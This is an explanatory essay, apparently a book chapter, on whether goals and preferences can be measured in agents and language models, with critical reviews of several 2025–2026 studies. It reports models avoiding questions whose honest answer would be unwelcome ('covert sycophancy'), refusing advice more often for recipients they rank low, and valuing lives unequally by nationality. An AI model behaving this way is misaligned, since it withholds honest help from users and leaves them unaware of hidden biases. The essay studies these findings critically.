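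Suppose a mouse can go left or right in a maze, and the cheese is on the left. With logarithms to base 2, a mouse that always goes left scores 1, and a mouse that goes either way half the time scores 0. For a mouse that goes left nine times in ten, the best prediction gives left a probability of 0.9, and the score is

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53.$$

If we allow $\beta$ to be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the position of the cheese. The formula alone doesn't distinguish wanting cheese from wanting to avoid it.

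An observer who doesn't know which utility function to test can try several and keep the one with the highest score. As with the list of goals for the robot, the result depends on which candidates the observer includes. If they include Shah's function, the twitching robot gets the highest possible score, and so does every other agent that never varies its choices. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is therefore informative only if the observer restricts the candidates to functions we would call goals.

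### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score measures how well a model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

One of their weaker examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a random walk is optimal. They argue that the definition, unless we qualify it, makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. But the formula gives this mouse a score of 0, as they acknowledge in a note. That seems right, as long as we take the score to measure how much we can learn about the mouse's goals from its behaviour. It would be a mistake to infer from the score that the mouse doesn't want cheese.

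The example does show that the measure can fail to distinguish not wanting something from being unable to get it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues that deals with part of this problem. Their method first estimates what an agent can do, then compares its behaviour on a task with the best it could have done with those abilities.

A more serious objection is that the same action can fit many different goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want the cheese now, or want to keep it for later. We could test some of these possibilities by offering it mozzarella or bread, but we can only test those we have thought of. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone could define goals precisely enough to avoid this problem outside toy examples.

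An agent's goals are even harder to infer when other agents are present. Suppose two mice can both smell the cheese and see each other move. If one moves away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so a model that treats one mouse as the only agent may predict both badly. Models that include both mice need further assumptions, such as whether the mice are competing, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

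Some researchers look for goals inside the system instead. Rajcic and Søgaard tested a version of this by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to predict from a network's weights which task the network had learned, and it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into two groups barely counts as a goal and another way of reading the weights might have worked. They are right, though, that different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, like the two drinks machines that made the same choices, so a detector that works on one system may fail on another.

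A system might not represent its goal separately. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task. The mice didn't need to represent the goal itself to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow, and argue that this mouse's goal depends partly on its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an observer has to choose which goals to test and how to model the situation, but some choices are better than others. In a maze where only the cheese is yellow, "the mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse wants something yellow" get the same score. If we put a yellow sponge at the other end, the two descriptions make different predictions, and where the mouse goes doesn't depend on which description we preferred.

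## Preferences measured in language models

Researchers can ask a language model directly which of two things it would prefer, thousands of times if necessary. Since 2025, several groups have used such questions to run economists' tests of preference on models. Some collect stated preferences, which a model reports without having to act on them. Others make the model carry out the task it chooses, and call the result a revealed preference. Either way, the researchers pick the options and decide which answers to accept.

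### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and tested 23 models on it. Each question described two outcomes and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only A or B. Because its answers often varied, the researchers asked most questions ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

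To turn the answers into utilities, they supposed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around an average $m_x$, with variance $v_x$. The chance that a model picks $x$ over $y$ then depends on

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}},$$

and equals the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $x$ averages 1 more than $y$ and both variances are 1/2, the model should pick $x$ 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it should pick each outcome half the time.

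Under Afriat's test, a single contradiction rules out a utility function. This formula tolerates a few, so Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by how well the fitted utilities predicted answers left out of the fit. The predictions were better for more capable models. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of results for three pairs are cycles.

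More capable models also assigned lotteries values closer to their expected utility. When asked questions without listed options, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models. But orderly answers needn't express values. A model that always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would predict its answers perfectly. The lotteries are a better test, since alphabetical order gives no reason to rank a gamble between its possible results. The trend with capability is also hard to interpret, because a more capable model would presumably produce fewer cycles when ranking cities by population too, whether or not it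 cared about population.

Training can replace a model's preference ranking fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues used a large model to simulate a citizens' assembly, then trained a small model to match the assembly's votes. The small model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

Their most disturbing results concern human lives. They offered models different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted the utility of $N$ lives in country $X$ with the curve

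$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

The curves for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, imply that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

This rate depends on how the model responds to the number of lives as well as to the country. Suppose both countries have the same slope $a$. One Japanese life is then worth $e^{(b_J - b_{US})/a}$ American lives, which equals ten when $b_J$ exceeds $b_{US}$ by $2.3a$. If $a$ is 1, the gap must be 2.3, but if the model responds so weakly to the number of lives that $a$ is 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. A slight preference for Japan would then look like a willingness to sacrifice nine extra people.

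Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person with certain tastes would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, they should be willing to pay $50 to switch from the second to the first. The models' answers departed from this rule so widely and persistently that no single utility function could reproduce them. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so the results don't contradict Mazeika's, but they show that a model can be much less consistent about amounts than a test for cycles would reveal.

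### Letting models answer "equal"

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels on the options or put the question after a long piece of software engineering text. In every check, the model still had to choose one of two options.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o compared the lives of people from different countries on two scales. On a five-point scale whose midpoint meant that it valued them equally, GPT-4o rated them about the same. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it ranked some countries above others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found.

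*Mind the Gap* (2026) extends the comparison to 24 models, which could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. On questions about stated preferences, the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent across models. Some models, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly answered that it depended. This may mean that the question left out something relevant, or that the model has no ranking of the two options at all. Either would differ from a tie, which a preference ordering allows. Forcing a choice hides these differences and makes the measured preferences complete, as the theory requires.

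Defenders of forced choice can reply that "equal" may just be a polite answer that developers have trained models to give. A model that has to allocate a single hospital bed can't answer "equal", and if it consistently leans towards one nationality, its users would want to know. This is a good reason to ask the forced-choice question, but not to treat the forced answer as the model's real value and the neutral answer as a disguise, since the model gives both in response to a prompt.

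If GPT-4o used nationality only to break ties between equal numbers of people, it would still save two Americans over one Japanese person, and the exchange rate would be close to one. The published rate suggests a stronger preference than that, but only if the fitted curves correctly separate the effect of nationality from the effect of the number of people.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

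Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a stated preference has no consequences for the model. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote A or B on the first line of its answer and then had to start the task it had chosen.

Economists use this kind of design with people because someone who will really receive the prize they choose has a reason to choose the one they want. This assumes that the person cares which prize they get, whereas the experiment is partly meant to find out whether a language model cares which task it does. Still, a model's choices between tasks are closer to what it does for users than its opinions about kayaks are.

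In the first experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Wang and colleagues called three of the six tasks tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative: crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 150 choices per task. For answers of the same length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

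This gap was larger in more capable models. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the gap's correlation with a standard capability index was 0.83. Among the nine that never do, it was 0.58, which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.10).

The researchers call this pattern "tedium aversion", but another difference between the tasks could explain it. Unlike a metaphor for regret, a temperature conversion has a correct answer, so each extra one is another chance to make a mistake. A model that avoided mistakes would choose short lists of conversions even if it didn't mind tedium. The existing choices fit either explanation, as with the two cleaning robots. The researchers could test this with a task that is dull but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word repeatedly.

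The second experiment used questions from the website Quora. A researcher selected 180 by hand, 20 in each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. Wang and colleagues created a tenth category, "leisure", by letting the models write about anything they liked and having Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that might have prompted the resulting texts. One of these questions was why scientists are suddenly discovering so much about fungi. Each model then made 900 choices between questions from different categories.

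Leisure questions came first for nearly every model, often by a wide margin. This shows that models choose to write the same sort of thing when picking between questions as when given no question. The word "leisure" also suggests that models enjoy a break from work, which the choices don't show. The leisure questions also differ from the rest because a model wrote them.

### Avoiding unwelcome truths

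To find out what makes a question attractive, Wang and colleagues used a larger set of 514 questions and 15 features, including how well written a question was and whether it was obscene. The 20 models did the labelling. The researchers then estimated the effect of each label on a model's choices, holding the others constant, and expressed it on the Elo scale used for chess players. A lead of $d$ points means winning with probability

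$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

| Label | Average effect across models |
|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 |
| High risk that an answer causes harm | −120 |
| An honest answer is very likely to be unwelcome | −310 |
| Explicit obscenity | −463 |

Each effect is relative to the mildest label for that feature, so a question whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome loses about 86 per cent of the time to an otherwise similar question whose answer wouldn't be.

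Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". They suggest that newer models avoid saying anything when the truth would be unflattering, rather than flattering users as older models did. This suggestion goes beyond the experiment, in which a model always had another question to answer. A model given only the awkward question might answer it honestly.

Another difficulty is that the main analysis uses each model's own labels for how unwelcome the truth would be, and pairs of models agreed on these labels only 73 per cent of the time on average. Wang and colleagues take it as support for their conclusion that a model strongly avoids questions it labels uncomfortable even when other models label them differently. But a question might be hard for a model to answer for some other reason, which could lead the model both to avoid it and to label it uncomfortable. They acknowledge that something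 correlated with their labels may be the real cause of a preference.

The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic work assignments published by OpenAI. Models tended to choose professional, scientific and technical work, and to avoid real estate. They agreed less about work tasks than about questions. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for nine sectors of the economy and 0.79 for the ten categories of question.

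Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, developers have no obvious reason to teach a model to dislike real estate. But Wang and colleagues couldn't check where any preference came from, because they didn't have access to the models before their final stages of training. The preferences could reflect a model's training text, which might well contain more enthusiasm for science than for real estate.

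Anthropic has reported similar tests in the system cards it publishes with new models, including those for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. Wang and colleagues note that these tests cover only the company's own models and five features of a task: how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it involves.

### Preferring whatever comes first

Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. The trend is much less certain on the work tasks, because many models tend to choose the first option or the second based on its position.

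A bias toward the first option can create cycles by itself. Suppose a model always picks the first of two drinks, and the experimenter offers tea before coffee, coffee before milk, and milk before tea. The model's choices then form a cycle, although the drinks had no effect on them. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias of the 20 models, favouring the first of two work tasks by odds of 257 to 1.

After excluding models with a position bias of at least 200 Elo points, Wang and colleagues got the following results:

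| | Models left | Correlation of cycles with capability | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Work tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

There is little evidence that more capable models have more coherent preferences about work, apart from their weaker position bias. Even for the questions, the trend was no longer significant when Wang and colleagues correlated the models' ranks instead of their scores (p = 0.13).

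They still prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model whose choices are circular is incoherent whatever the reason. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, think a model may always answer A when it has no preference between two outcomes, because it isn't allowed to say that it has none. When they averaged the answers over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into an even split, the fitted utilities predicted the remaining answers much better.

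That improvement doesn't show that the model was indifferent. A utility function for outcomes can't represent a preference for the letter A, so removing the letter's influence would improve the fit whatever made the model favor A. Somebody who is indifferent between two jobs has compared them, whereas a model that always answers A may not have used the descriptions at all. The dispute is partly about what counts as the same option. If we treated "real estate, listed first" and "real estate, listed second" as different options, some of the cycles would disappear, but we would learn less about real estate from the ranking.

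### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

When the results of a choice are uncertain, an observer needs to know what the agent believes as well as what it chose to infer its preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked four models for their beliefs and decisions separately, using medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, fever in children or crying infants. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

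The researchers supplied a formula with three unknown costs: $c_{FP}$ for diagnosing a healthy patient, $c_{FN}$ for missing an ill one and $c_D$ for deferring. The expected costs of the three actions are then

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \text{defer: } c_D.$$

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5, and the probability of illness is 0.3. Diagnosing then has an expected cost of 0.7, ruling the illness out 1.2 and deferring 0.5, so the model should defer. Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best fit many such decisions, allowing for some randomness. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

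They also asked each model what costs it would use, and compared how often its decisions matched each set of costs:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs refitted after the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
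| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models were poor at describing their own trade-offs, often exaggerating how much worse it was to miss an illness than to diagnose one wrongly. The comparison favours the fitted costs, though, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tests. A very low cost of deferring would match nearly all of those decisions, so the match wouldn't show that the model had weighed anything.

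The last column shows the clearest limit to the method. Telling GPT-5 with high reasoning the probability it had given in another conversation added no new evidence about the patient. If its decisions had come from that probability and a fixed set of costs, they should not have changed. Instead, it deferred less, and the costs that fitted its decisions changed substantially. Its decisions matched the new costs in every case and had matched the old ones fairly well, but its preferences differed between the two prompts.

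Supplying the correct probabilities had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its beliefs alone changed, but these predictions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. When they also used costs refitted to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. Refitting the costs helps explain what happened, but nobody could have done it in advance because it requires the new decisions.

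Predictions were better when the prompt specified which costs a model should use. Predictions that assumed the model fully adopted these costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. But models often followed the instructions imperfectly. The fitted costs moved away from those in the prompt in 12.5 per cent of tests with GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25 per cent at minimal reasoning.

All of these results rely on the probabilities the models reported. Adding random errors of about 10 per cent to those probabilities hardly changed the fitted costs, but a systematic error could matter more. If a model can't defer and starts to diagnose an illness at a reported probability of 0.2, it seems to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it really acts as though the probability were 0.4, the ratio is only 1.5. Yamin and colleagues got similar costs when they asked for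 the probabilities in other ways, which makes a large systematic error less likely.

### Do measured preferences affect anything else?

If a ranking reflects a model's goals, it should help predict what the model does in other situations. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked five unnamed frontier models to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list, and these rankings had correlations above 0.9 with those from the pairwise comparisons. When asked to rank the names alphabetically, the models gave quite a different order, so they weren't just producing any convenient list.

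When a user asked which of two recipients to support, all five models tended to recommend the one they ranked higher, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This is unsurprising, since "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are almost the same question. All five also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, and a user wouldn't know that the chance of a refusal depended on the model's ranking.

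Slama and colleagues then told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred. For one of these, accuracy rose from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no clear effect.

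Preferences made no detectable difference on harder tasks that required several steps and tools. But the study used only ten recipients and 69 tasks, so it could have missed a small effect. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful may suppress a model's preferences when it is working for a user, or that the rankings may reflect associations from its training text and have little influence on anything else. If the first explanation is right, the preferences could still matter in other circumstances.

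In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested more directly whether preferred outcomes motivate models. They used Mazeika's method to fit utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

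Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman had the model write each piece twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Other language models judged which version was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

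| What the prompt changed | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a special effort, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is based on 8,400 pairs of texts and is indistinguishable from chance. Appealing to the models for effort did improve their texts, which shows that they could write better and that the judges could tell. Bigger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting models reason before they wrote essays. The models wrote no better when 1,000 lives could be saved than in a competition with nothing at stake.

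This result is strong evidence against assuming that a model will work to bring about the outcomes it ranks higher. Guala counts something as a preference only if behaviour changes systematically as incentives change, and in this experiment the models' writing didn't. A committed behaviourist could answer that the models have consistent preferences when choosing between outcomes, and that how much effort to make is a separate choice. But the word "preference" would then lose most of its predictive value.

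The results for harmful outcomes, however, show that the consequences in a prompt can affect how well a model writes. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and left them out of the rankings. If they had included them, the models would probably have ranked them very low, and utility might then have predicted some of the differences in quality. But the poorer writing may come from training against harmful requests rather than from a general tendency to work for preferred outcomes. The researchers also couldn't afford to test the most capable models.

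Games provide another comparison, because a model's moves decide who gets what. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes preferences by four features that the researchers chose: the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality between them and the effect on the environment. They fitted these preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then tried to predict the results of the last round of each game, when the model has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would end up with.

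### One model, several rankings

Even within the same kind of game, a model's preferences can depend on how researchers describe the game. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in research for the US Federal Reserve, report that most models split money equally when deciding how much to give someone else. The models seemed to dislike inequality more than people do in similar experiments. When the description hid the social setting, they moved towards taking the largest payoff. Telling the model to play a particular character had less effect.

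A model's choices change much more when it takes on another persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and asked which they would complete. They fitted utilities to the choices for the ordinary helpful assistant and for other personas described in the prompt. The utilities for an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.146).

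Gilg and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the models' activations, the thousands of internal numbers a model produces while it reads a task. The probe predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of these numbers. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation with the assistant's utilities of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

They then changed Gemma's activations along the direction the probe had found, raising them for one task and lowering them for the other. At the strongest setting they used, Gemma chose the raised task 99 per cent of the time, and only 1 per cent when they reversed the change. Changing the activations in a random direction had no such effect. Someone who believes that a preference is whatever state plays the right role in producing choices could reasonably count this state as a preference. They couldn't do the same for a drinks machine that only looks up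 its answers in a table.

The same direction partly predicts what the evil persona chooses. When applied to Gemma's activations as it played this persona, the assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.243 with the persona's utilities, although the two personas' utilities tend to disagree. The probe must therefore be detecting more than the assistant's preferences. For example, it scores harmful tasks below harmless ones when Gemma is playing the assistant, and above them when Gemma is playing the evil persona. The correlation still leaves about 94 per cent of the variation unexplained, and a persona's choices may also depend on other parts of the model.

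The direction represents more than preferences between tasks. Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on choices of task, but it also gives higher scores to true statements than to false ones. The direction may reflect something more general, such as whether a text suits the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues argue against the simplest version of this idea, that the probe only measures obedience to the prompt, because changing the activations can make Gemma choose tasks that go against its persona.

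A utility function fitted to a model's choices under one persona therefore predicts its choices poorly under another. Even though the model's weights and the pool of tasks are the same, anyone predicting its next choice also needs to know which persona it has adopted.
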